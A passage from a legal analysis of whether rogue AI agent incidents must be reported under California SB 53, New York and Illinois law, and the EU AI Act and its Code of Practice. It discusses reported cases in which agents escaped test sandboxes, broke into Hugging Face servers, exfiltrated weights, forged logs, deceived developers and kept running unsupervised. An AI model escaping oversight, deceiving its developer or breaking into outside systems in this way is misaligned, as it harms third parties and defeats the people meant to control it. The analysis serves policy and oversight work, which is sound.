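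Bauer-Kahan was more critical, saying that SB 53 seemed to leave "gaping holes" in the information the state could get about a serious cyberattack and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. She also expected the state to learn more from the companies' voluntary disclosures than from reports under SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, had told KQED in July that it was still strong but that his work on the subject wasn't finished.

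Outsiders would find it hard to resolve her doubts about compliance. A developer that hasn't filed a report may have had no critical safety incident, which is plausible given the narrow definition, or it may have had one and not reported it. The reports are also confidential. Snow's testimony didn't suggest that companies already understood their duties well, since he said his office had briefed frontier developers on them after the summer's incidents and planned further meetings.

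Cal OES may learn about some of these events from the summaries of internal risk assessments that large frontier developers must send it, normally every three months. Snow said these summaries would help the office identify patterns of risk. A summary could include an attack that falls outside all four categories, but only if the developer considers the attack relevant to catastrophic risk. The developer has to make much the same judgment under the deception category.

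Snow told the committee that Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement SB 53, still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the state's unfinished tasks.

That month the state also sued OpenAI over the attack. The Attorney General's complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its caption. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". These allegations resemble parts of the deception category, but they don't contradict Cal OES's conclusion, because a deceptive and foreseeable attack can still fall short of a critical safety incident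 if it doesn't demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

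## What counts as a serious incident under the EU AI Act

The EU's definition of a reportable event covers more kinds of harm than the US state laws do, and in much smaller amounts. Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
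- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act's list of harms that count as serious incidents does not include losing control of an agent, so an agent could run unsupervised for a month without causing one if none of the listed harms followed.

The European Commission has explained these terms only in a draft. Article 73 of the EU AI Act required it to issue guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025. It published its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* that September and took comments until 7 November. Later that month, the Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the act, still described the guidance as under preparation, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The draft is visibly unfinished, with several lists ending in bracketed dots and one sentence stopping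 at a colon. It also covers only high-risk systems, not the reporting duty in Article 55. But both duties use the term "serious incident", so the draft is still the best evidence of how the Commission understands it.

### How serious the harm must be

A rogue agent easily meets the first half of the definition. The European Commission gives "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident or malfunction, and an agent acting against its instructions fits that description. It is harder to determine whether the behavior led to one of the listed harms.

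Serious harm to health includes life-threatening injuries, hospital stays and temporary impairment of a body function. A broken wrist would probably qualify, as it would in the three states, but a bruise would not. The draft also counts psychological illness that keeps someone from significant life activities. If an agent harassed a person into a breakdown, that could be a serious incident in the EU, but the states' phrase "bodily injury" might not cover it.

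Critical infrastructure means the facilities, equipment and networks needed to provide an essential service. The main obstacle to counting a rogue agent's disruption of it as a serious incident is that the disruption must be irreversible. Some of the draft's examples are physical, such as the permanent loss of a power substation or a satellite. An agent working through computers is more likely to cause another kind of loss the draft lists, that of essential records, such as patient data or financial transactions, that nobody can reliably restore. If an agent cut off a city's electricity for a day, the disruption would not be irreversible on this reading, although it might well harm somebody's health. If the provider can't yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible, it should still file an initial report under the draft.

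Article 3(49) does not say that a breach of fundamental rights must be serious, but the Commission adds that condition to spare authorities reports they don't need to act on. In its view, providers should report only breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". In all three of its examples, an AI system wrongly excludes or misidentifies people, such as job applicants rejected because of their ethnicity.

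The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects privacy and personal data, so an agent that took the records of several hundred thousand people might meet this test. But this only counts if somebody breached an obligation, and EU law places obligations on companies and authorities rather than on agents. A hacked company may have protected its data properly and broken no law. The 53 user images that OpenAI's agents posted online may point to a breach by OpenAI, but so few images are unlikely to count as a large-scale interference.

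The Commission's test for property combines usability and cost. Damage is serious if it leaves the property unusable for its intended purpose. The repair bill or loss of value does not decide the matter, but should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. Suppose an agent corrupts the control software of a machine that cost €400,000. The minimum is then:

0.05 × €400,000 = €20,000

If the owner can restore the machine for €15,000, the harm is not serious under this test. If the repair costs €25,000, the provider would still have to consider whether the machine had become unusable, how permanent the damage was, and who else it affected.

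The minimum is a percentage rather than a fixed sum, so ruining one laptop could meet it, whereas the US definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion. However, a footnote in the draft says that seriousness should generally reflect the scale and monetary value of the harm, so a provider could argue that ruining one laptop is not serious enough.

This test suits machines and buildings better than the kinds of property that rogue agents have affected so far. The draft's passage on property does not discuss theft, money or data. If an agent steals $3 million in cryptocurrency, the coins still work and need no repair, although the owner has lost all of them, which sounds like serious harm to property in the ordinary sense. Hugging Face mainly lost private code, passwords and control of some servers, so a claim that it suffered serious property harm would depend largely on points the draft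 leaves open.

The draft's criteria for environmental harm come from EU environmental law and cover how extensive, lasting and reversible the damage is. An agent would probably need access to industrial equipment to cause such harm, for instance by opening a valve at a chemical plant.

### Harm that an agent causes indirectly

The word "indirectly" extends the definition to harm that occurs through another person's decision. In one of the European Commission's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on it, and the patient gets the wrong treatment. The basic test is whether the harm would have happened, or probably would have, without the incident. If an agent disabled a laboratory's computers and a patient had a stroke while waiting for a delayed result, the agent could have indirectly caused the stroke even though it never accessed a medical device.

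The draft then limits this chain of causes by counting harm only if people were using the system for its intended purpose or misusing it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Harm from users' unexpected errors doesn't count. A shopkeeper who asks an agent to manage stock is using it as intended, so this limit wouldn't exclude harm from the agent breaking into suppliers' computers. It's less clear whether harm counts if someone downloads a model, removes its safety training and lets it act on its own. People have been removing safety training from open-weight models for years, which makes this misuse hard to call unforeseeable, but a provider could still argue that it was.

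A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the limit is harder to apply under Article 55. The draft doesn't settle how to apply it.

### Why Article 73 would seldom cover a rogue agent

The reporting duty in Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For these uses, whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, not its capabilities. A general coding agent that breaks into a power company is still not intended to manage the electricity supply, and the agents in OpenAI's tests were not intended for any of the listed uses either.

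A business can turn a general agent into a high-risk system by giving it a high-risk job, such as screening job applicants. Under Article 25, the business may then become the system's provider. The EU's 2026 amendment confirms that the original provider is no longer the provider of that system. The original provider must still give the new one information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. The duty to report would therefore move from the company that understands the agent's software to one that may know little about it.

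Some of the high-risk systems that could do the most damage fall largely outside Article 73, because it makes an exception for providers that already report under equivalent EU laws. The European Commission applies this exception to AI that manages digital infrastructure, road traffic, or water, gas and electricity supplies. If an agent running a water network ruined the pumps, the provider would report it under those other laws. The 2026 amendment also moves machinery out of the AI Act's ordinary high-risk rules. The Commission must add matching requirements, including a version of Article 73, to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. An agent that controls a warehouse robot may then fall under the machinery rules instead of the AI Act's ordinary high-risk rules.

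Article 73 does not yet cover any high-risk systems, because the European Union has postponed the rules that define them until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. It says it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

The delay can last much longer for systems already on the market, because the rules will apply to them only after a significant design change. If one unit was lawfully sold before the rules start, later units of the same model are also exempt until such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Providers often update agents by replacing the underlying model, so the length of the delay for agents will often depend on whether that counts as a significant change, which the amendment does not specify.

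Article 73 also sets a shorter reporting deadline for a "widespread infringement", which can be a breach of EU law that is merely likely to harm people's collective interests in several countries. The European Commission reads this as applying only to events that are also serious incidents, so it does not create a separate duty to report harm that hasn't happened yet.

### A duty on models with a definition written for systems

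The duty on general-purpose models in Article 55(1)(c) avoids most of these obstacles because it applies whatever anyone uses the model for. Its weakness is that it relies on the definition in Article 3(49), which describes a malfunction of an AI system, and a model on its own is only one part of a system. The European Commission acknowledges in the draft that the act defines "serious incident" only for systems.

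The act's preamble helps somewhat by linking the model to whatever happens when someone builds it into a product. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115*, a provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The mismatch between models and systems matters little for agents, because a model combined with a program that carries out its commands is an AI system under the act. If an agent ruins a company's equipment, a system has malfunctioned and use of the model has caused the harm.

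The mismatch matters much more when weights leave the developer's control (sighting B). If a thief copies the weights from a server, no AI system has necessarily malfunctioned. If the model copies itself out, a system has clearly misbehaved, but the Act also requires one of the four harms, which may come months later or never. The developer has arguably lost property, although it still has its own copy. Under Article 3(49) alone, a developer could plausibly conclude that it had nothing to report yet.

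### Cybersecurity breaches and self-exfiltration in the Code

The Commission relies on the voluntary Code of Practice to fill this gap. Under Commitment 9 of the Code's safety and security chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories agree to report serious incidents throughout a model's life. The Code lists the events that require an initial report and sets a deadline for each. Most of these events also appear in Article 3(49), but "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks" does not.

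This item doesn't require an injury or property damage. The provider also doesn't need to be certain that its model led to the breach, only to suspect it with reasonable likelihood. The Code's glossary defines "(self-)exfiltration" as access to a model's weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorized actor. A developer that finds its weights on a stranger's server would therefore not need to determine whether a thief or the model put them there. Unauthorized access could count even if the weights were not copied.

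These breaches may not be reportable in themselves. The item appears in a measure on deadlines, which assumes that a serious incident has already occurred. The glossary also gives the AI Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation of the Code, and Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity. On a narrow reading, a breach would be reportable only if it caused one of the four statutory harms, and the item would just set the provider's deadline for reporting it.

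The broader reading seems closer to what the Code's drafters intended. Self-exfiltration need not cause any of the four harms, so it would be odd for the Code to list it as a reportable event but require a report only after one of those harms had occurred. Commentators have generally read the list this way. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* counts major cybersecurity breaches among the Code's serious incidents, alongside deaths and irreversible damage to infrastructure. But the Code cannot amend the act, and a court interpreting Article 55 could still prefer the narrow reading.

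The Commission's reporting template supports the Code's reading of "serious incident" but doesn't settle the question, because a form can't add events to the statute. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025) dates the template to 4 November 2025 and notes that its fields follow Commitment 9. According to act legal, the events to report include exfiltration of weights and cyberattacks. The Commission offers the form as a way to show compliance with Article 55, which suggests that it expects similar reports from providers that haven't signed the Code. Act legal also reports that the Commission says filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may encourage providers to report doubtful cases.

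Even on the broader reading, providers must decide which breaches are "serious", a word the glossary does not define. The glossary treats examples introduced by "including" as the minimum that a term covers. Applied literally, that rule would make every cyberattack involving a model a serious breach. A company with hundreds of millions of users would then have to report every case in which a petty criminal used its model to guess a password, which is very unlikely to be the intention. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also says the act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

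The Hugging Face attack is an easier case because agents took control of another company's production servers. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable under the act, but warns that future incidents may not be.

The Code also defines "loss of control", which the US state laws leave undefined, as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories have to assess and reduce this risk, but they don't have to report each time it appears, and the same applies to deception. If an agent escapes its test environment without causing a serious breach or other listed harm, the event is probably what the Code calls a near miss, a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't.

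The AI Office can still learn of a near miss, but more slowly. Signatories must give the office a Model Report, which explains why they consider a model's risks acceptable. If a near miss materially undermines that explanation, they must update the report and send it to the office within five business days of approving the update. As with California's summaries of internal risk assessments, the developer decides whether the event matters enough to include.

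### Who has signed and what binds the others

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the reporting commitment. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. The large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, were not on the list. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its safety and security work matched the Code.

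In the 2026 amendment, the European Union describes codes like this one as having "limited legal effect" and states that they do not create a presumption of conformity, although act legal calls the Code's commitments "binding obligations". Providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate to show that they comply with the act. If a signatory failed to report stolen weights, the AI Office would presumably have to show that the company had breached Article 55 rather than the Code, but it could cite the company's commitment as evidence of what the article requires.

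Article 55 applies equally to providers that haven't signed the Code of Practice. They can demonstrate compliance through other appropriate methods, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. But because they never agreed to the Code's list, they have more room to argue that a break-in is not a serious incident unless it causes one of the four statutory harms. Unless it has since signed, Meta is one of these providers, and its models were among those that broke into real systems during tests in 2026.

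The AI Office can request information without waiting for an incident report. It sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This power helps once officials have heard of an incident, but not when only the developer knows about it.

### Sightings that qualify without an injury

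In California, New York and Illinois, an agent that has harmed nobody is reportable only if it deceived its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Article 3(49) requires harm, but damage to property, infrastructure or fundamental rights is enough, so any of the five kinds of sighting could qualify without an injury if the agent had done enough damage. The Code goes further if the breaches it lists count even without such harm. Sighting B, a copy of the weights on outside servers, would then qualify as soon as the developer had good reason to suspect it. Sighting D, an intrusion by an unknown agent, would qualify if the attack was serious and the provider learned that its model was responsible. Sighting A might qualify as a breach of the developer's own network, provided that the duty covers unreleased models. Sightings C and E would not qualify merely because an agent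 kept working after its user had left or because it paid for its own servers. Neither involves a break-in, and openly published weights have no secure storage to escape from. The agent that stole $3 million might not be reportable in any of the three states, but it would probably be reportable under the Code because it used stolen passwords to get into the exchange.

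## Whether the EU duty reaches models still in testing

The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from an internal test, and a model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the break-in. An event like this can do enough harm to count as a serious incident, but Article 55 does not cover it if the AI Act does not apply to models still in testing. Lawyers, lawmakers and the European Commission disagree about whether the Act applies, and by 6 December 2026 no court or formal decision had settled the question.

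### What the exemption covers

The AI Act is "product legislation", Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. Most of its duties start when someone places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time as part of a business, even for free. The Act can also apply to an AI system when someone puts it into service, by supplying it to a first user or starting to use it themselves in the EU.

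Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before an AI system or model is placed on the market or put into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

A developer whose agent has escaped from a test can argue from these provisions that the Act did not yet apply and no report was due, because it was still testing the model and had offered it to nobody. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He thinks the law was never meant for agents that escape during tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that such an agent had been put into service.

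His last point is hard to answer because OpenAI did not supply the model in the Hugging Face attack to anyone. The model stayed on OpenAI's computers, and only its commands reached the outside world.

The exception for real-world testing fits these incidents poorly, even though Hugging Face's servers were real. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. This describes something a developer plans, such as trying out a hiring tool on real applicants. OpenAI had planned for its test to stay inside a laboratory or simulation. Anthropic's incidents fit a little better, because its test environment had live internet access and the models were dealing with real organizations without anyone realizing it. But nobody at Anthropic had set out to run a real-world trial.

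### One of the models was already on sale

Bastians and Herbosch concluded in October that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, which is enough to explain the difference. Assuming the model was available in the EU, a July test of it came after its placement on the market, so the exemption did not cover that test. OpenAI could then have to file a report because of GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack, even if the Act did not apply to the internal model.

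OpenAI could raise two objections. The first is that the tested version was a separate, unreleased model, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. That seems weak, because the Commission's guidelines count a provider's later changes as part of the same model. The second, better objection is that the internal model would have broken in without GPT-5.6 Sol, which played the smaller part. This argument could succeed under the draft guidance's test of cause if OpenAI's logs supported it.

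If the same attack had involved only the internal model, the agents would have taken the same passwords from the same servers, but the duty to report would depend entirely on how broad the exemption is. Attacks involving only internal models may well be more common, since developers test their newest models before releasing them. The involvement of a released model is a poor measure of how dangerous an escape was or how badly the authorities needed to know about it.

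It is also unclear whether the exemption applies to the agents on the German wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, neither OpenAI nor the Commission has publicly addressed the question.

### Arguments for covering unreleased models

Commission officials have offered broader arguments, which would not require a released model to be involved.

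One argument is based on the effects of an escape. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission "won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so on this view the July attack made the Act enforceable. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

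The comparison explains well why a regulator would want to know, but it is less convincing as a reading of the Act, because placing a model on the market depends on somebody supplying it, not on whom it affects. If a prototype car rolls out of a factory and hits a shop in Lyon, it has affected an EU business without having been put on sale.

The Commission has also said that using a model internally, including in the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic were running, might count as placing it on the market. It told MLex (2026) that it would assess each incident case by case. The Act's preamble gives some support to counting internal use. Under Recital 97, the duties on general-purpose models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This suggests that the duties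 may apply to a model used internally for a process that is essential to a product.

Andrš considers the question especially important because developers increasingly use AI systems in their own research and may come to rely on them to build their successors. A model that writes much of a chatbot's code could well be essential to that chatbot, but this is less obvious for a model taking a hacking test, even though the same model may do both. A recital can only help to interpret the Act's articles, however, and the definition of putting a system into service refers to use in the EU. A company that runs its internal models only in American data centers could therefore argue that it has not put them into service.

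The third argument relies on the idea of a model's life cycle. The Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Code of Practice takes the same approach, and there is support for it in the Act as well:

- Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use.
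- Recital 115 mentions serious incidents caused by a model's development.
- The duty to notify the Commission about a model that will pass the compute threshold can begin long before the model is finished.

These provisions would make little sense if the Act didn't apply to a model until its release. But they don't remove the exemption, so the two have to be reconciled. A developer could argue that the life-cycle duties apply only to models that are on the market or headed there, and so never cover a model intended only for research. The internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would fit that description.

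Even for models meant for sale, it is uncertain when the duty begins. Suppose a model escapes from a test in March, wrecks a company's servers, and goes on sale in June. On the Commission's reading, the developer owes a report in March. If the exemption applies until release, the developer owes nothing in March, and it is unclear whether the June release creates a duty to report the earlier incident. If the developer canceled the release because of the escape, it might never owe a report. The worst incidents could then be the least likely to reach the AI Office. A signatory to the Code would find it awkward to argue that the exemption lasts until release, given the Code's life-cycle approach.

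A fourth argument emerged in December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that, despite the exemption, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This could be a good way to hold a company responsible for careless testing, but it would not necessarily establish a duty to report. The Commission could show that OpenAI had assessed its risks badly without deciding whether OpenAI had to report the results.

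### Who finds the exemption too broad

Scannell, who doubts that the Act reaches models still in testing, also told MLex that it "is not enough to regulate frontier AI models" after recent advances, particularly in cybersecurity. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that assessing incidents case by case does not give companies legal certainty. He wants the Commission to explain as soon as possible how it interprets the exemption. If the exemption does cover models that break out of their tests, he thinks the Act needs updating, because the risk arises once the technology exists, even if the public has no access to it.

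Risto Uuk rejects the broad reading. He heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, and told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that leaves a controlled environment.

A sensible reason to exempt research is that developers try out many unfinished versions of a model, most of which never affect anyone outside the company, and the AI Office has little use for paperwork about each one. This is a much weaker reason to exempt incident reports. A report is due only if a test causes serious harm, so covering tests would add few reports, and those would be useful to the AI Office.

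On the Act's text alone, Scannell has the stronger argument about a model that its developer keeps only for research. The Commission has the stronger argument once a model is on sale, and a reasonable one if the developer is preparing to sell it. Most of the practical reasons favor the Commission in all three situations, because a model in testing may have fewer safeguards than the released version. But a court might not let the Commission fill a gap in the Act by interpretation.

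### What OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission

OpenAI and Anthropic contacted the Commission before this question was settled. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters on 31 July that, according to Commission officials, both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, so the Commission must have known of it by then. Anthropic published its cases on 30 July.

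According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face incident, but a company can inform officials without filing a report under the Act.

The record on the German wiki is less clear. In early September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed OpenAI's report but would not give its filing date. He added that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. The Next Web calls the filing date the crucial detail, since a report is due without undue delay and the agents had first edited the wiki in May. It also notes that nobody has explained which provision OpenAI filed the report under.

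Euractiv, however, wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The confirmation deserves more weight because it came from a named spokesperson, while Euractiv mentions the wiki only in passing and gives no source for its claim. OpenAI may have filed the report only after journalists started asking about the wiki, which would partly explain the conflicting accounts, but this is a guess.

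The third case concerns RubyGems, an online registry of shared software. Independent researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, before agents used a malicious package in the July attack. They said the agents had looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws.

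A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that OpenAI had filed no formal report. The facts do not establish that the Act required one, although Euractiv and Soares both say it did. OpenAI disputes the most serious allegation, and the threshold for a serious incident is unclear.

### Why a filing does not prove a duty

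A company may report an incident without having to, so these filings don't establish that OpenAI accepts a duty to report what its agents do during tests. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI probably didn't have to report the wiki incident. Nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and a neglected website full of agents' messages is far from serious harm to property.

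OpenAI had good reasons to file even if the Act did not require it. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and insisting on a narrow reading of the Act would have looked bad the same week OpenAI promised to disclose more about misaligned agents. The Commission's willingness to receive the report also proves little about whether OpenAI had a duty to file, because a regulator has no reason to refuse useful information.

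The Hugging Face report is a better sign that OpenAI thought it had to report, since the harm in that incident was much greater. But even if OpenAI did think so, that may have been because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. In that case, the report would not show whether OpenAI thinks the duty covers unreleased models.

OpenAI's silence about the RubyGems incident is just as ambiguous. OpenAI may have decided that the incident was not serious, that the exemption covered it, or both. It may also have been late or in breach of the Act. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious incidents" narrowly and reporting only the worst one. That would make sense if OpenAI had reported only Hugging Face, but Regnier confirmed a report about thousands of unwanted wiki edits, which a company applying a strict threshold would be unlikely to report. Public attention may explain the pattern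 better than any legal theory, since the story was in the international press by the time the Commission confirmed the wiki report.

### The AI Office's information requests

In addition to receiving what companies chose to send it, the AI Office began sending formal requests for information on 24 August. These went to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, according to MLex. They asked how companies protect their models against security threats, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also asked about copyright that week, so this was a general check on the industry as well as a response to the summer's attacks.

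One of the questions concerned the central issue in those attacks. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the AI Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Commission could hardly ask about this without also asking about testing.

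On the same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks by their agents. According to Euronews, the two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. The scientific panel had raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent a further round of questions in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026) reports that Regnier confirmed on 25 November that each company had received two requests and answered both,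 with the second replies arriving only the day before. He declined to say how many incidents the companies had listed.

The November questions fit two of the Commission's arguments for applying the Act. Answers about where the EU was affected could help show an impact on the EU market, and answers about risk assessments could help show that the companies had managed their risks badly. But the questions don't establish that either argument is right, and answering them was not a concession that the Act covers the companies' tests. The companies may have preferred cooperation to a dispute with a regulator that had just gained the power to fine them.

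These requests matter partly because a report may not give the AI Office enough information. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident. The AI Office therefore has to get much of its information from the company whose agents caused the incident, and it can ask follow-up questions only about incidents it knows of.

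Even if the exemption were clarified, it would be unclear what the AI Office could do about an unreleased model. Soares reports that the office can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. These measures do little about a model that was never available there. Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, adds that a provider can reply that it has shut the model down and now uses another. He suggests that regulators specify which precautions they could demand, such as cutting models off from the internet until a safety problem is fixed.

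Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. It had found neither company in breach of the Act. If the Commission does open proceedings, the provisions it relies on should show whether it is prepared to argue that the Act covers a model still in testing. It may prefer a case based on GPT-5.6 Sol or poor risk assessment, which would leave the exemption largely unaddressed.

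## Deadlines, contents of a report and penalties

A report's value to the authority depends on how soon it arrives and how much it contains. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois will give them three. But the start date can matter more than the length of the deadline. OpenAI saw the first warning signs about eight weeks before it connected its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, and the deadline could have run from any of several dates in between.

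### The deadlines compared

| Law | Ordinary deadline | What starts it | Special deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | "Discovering the critical safety incident" | 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | "A determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has | 24 hours, as in California |
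| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Determining, or having enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred | 24 hours, as in California |
| EU, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | None |
| EU, Code of Practice | 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | Learning that the provider's model was involved | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
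| EU, Article 73, from December 2027 | As soon as a link to the AI system is reasonably likely, and within 15 days at most | For the 15-day limit, becoming aware of the serious incident | 10 days for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |

California's wording comes from AGORA's copy of SB 53 and New York's from the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists the shorter deadline and the "reasonable belief" standard as differences between the two laws. Capitol News Illinois says Illinois's 72 hours run from when the developer identifies the incident, but omits the second starting point.

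Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but the Code of Practice does for its signatories. Reports of a rogue agent would most often fall under the five-day limit, which covers cyberattacks and the theft or self-exfiltration of weights. Providers have ten days to report a death. The shorter limit for break-ins makes sense because they can spread to other systems while the provider investigates. A provider that hasn't signed the Code only has to report without undue delay, though the AI Office could cite the Code's limits as evidence of what is reasonable.

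The states' 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose an agent gets into a hospital's network and keeps changing the settings on infusion pumps. Lives are at risk, but nurses have caught every change before anyone was hurt. Unless the agent has also deceived its developer in the way the statutes describe, this is not a critical safety incident, and the 24-hour rule doesn't apply until the first injury.

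In California and New York, the developer must send the urgent warning to an appropriate authority, such as the police, which may not be the office that collects incident reports. SB 53 makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour one but doesn't specify whether a developer that has called the police must still file with Cal OES, so doing both would be safer.

### When a developer has discovered an incident

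SB 53 doesn't define "discovering". A developer might learn on a Monday that an agent has left its sandbox and forged a log, and conclude only a month later that this is a critical safety incident. If the deadline runs from the day the developer learned the facts, the report is due 15 days after that Monday. If it runs from the conclusion, the developer largely controls the date, because the statute sets no time limit for reaching one. A delay is easy to justify in the deception category, since a careful company could spend weeks deciding whether an agent's behavior demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The 15 days also don't start when a developer should have discovered an incident but didn't look.

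New York's second starting point closes most of this gap because it requires only facts that would justify believing an incident has occurred, even if nobody at the company has drawn that conclusion. The sensible reading is that the deadline runs from the earlier of the two starting points. A developer might argue that the word "or" lets it count from its later determination instead, but then the second starting point would almost never matter, because a company will rarely determine that an incident has occurred before it has reason to believe so.

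When someone has seen an agent but nobody has traced it to a model, usually no developer's deadline is running. The state laws cover only incidents that pertain to the developer's own frontier models, and the Code's deadlines run from when the provider learns that its model was involved. A victim can therefore publish a detailed account of an attack without triggering a reporting deadline for any developer.

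Under New York's wording, the reporting period could begin before attribution if the developer already held the missing facts. By 16 July, OpenAI had staff who knew of the May escapes and the June alarm, and it could read Hugging Face's public description of an attack by an autonomous agent. Different people may have held these facts, and each alone might have meant little. The statute refers to what "the frontier developer" learns, not what any one employee learns, which favors combining what employees knew. But it doesn't explicitly require this, and a court might hesitate to treat a company as knowing something that none of its staff had worked out.

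Automatic alarms raise a similar problem. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that nonprofits such as METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. If such a monitor flags an escape early on Saturday and nobody opens the alert until Tuesday, the 72 hours may have just begun or just run out, depending on whether they start when the alert is sent or when someone reads it. It is hard to say that a company has learned of an escape when nobody there has read the alert, but a rule that ignores unread alerts would favor companies that don't check them.

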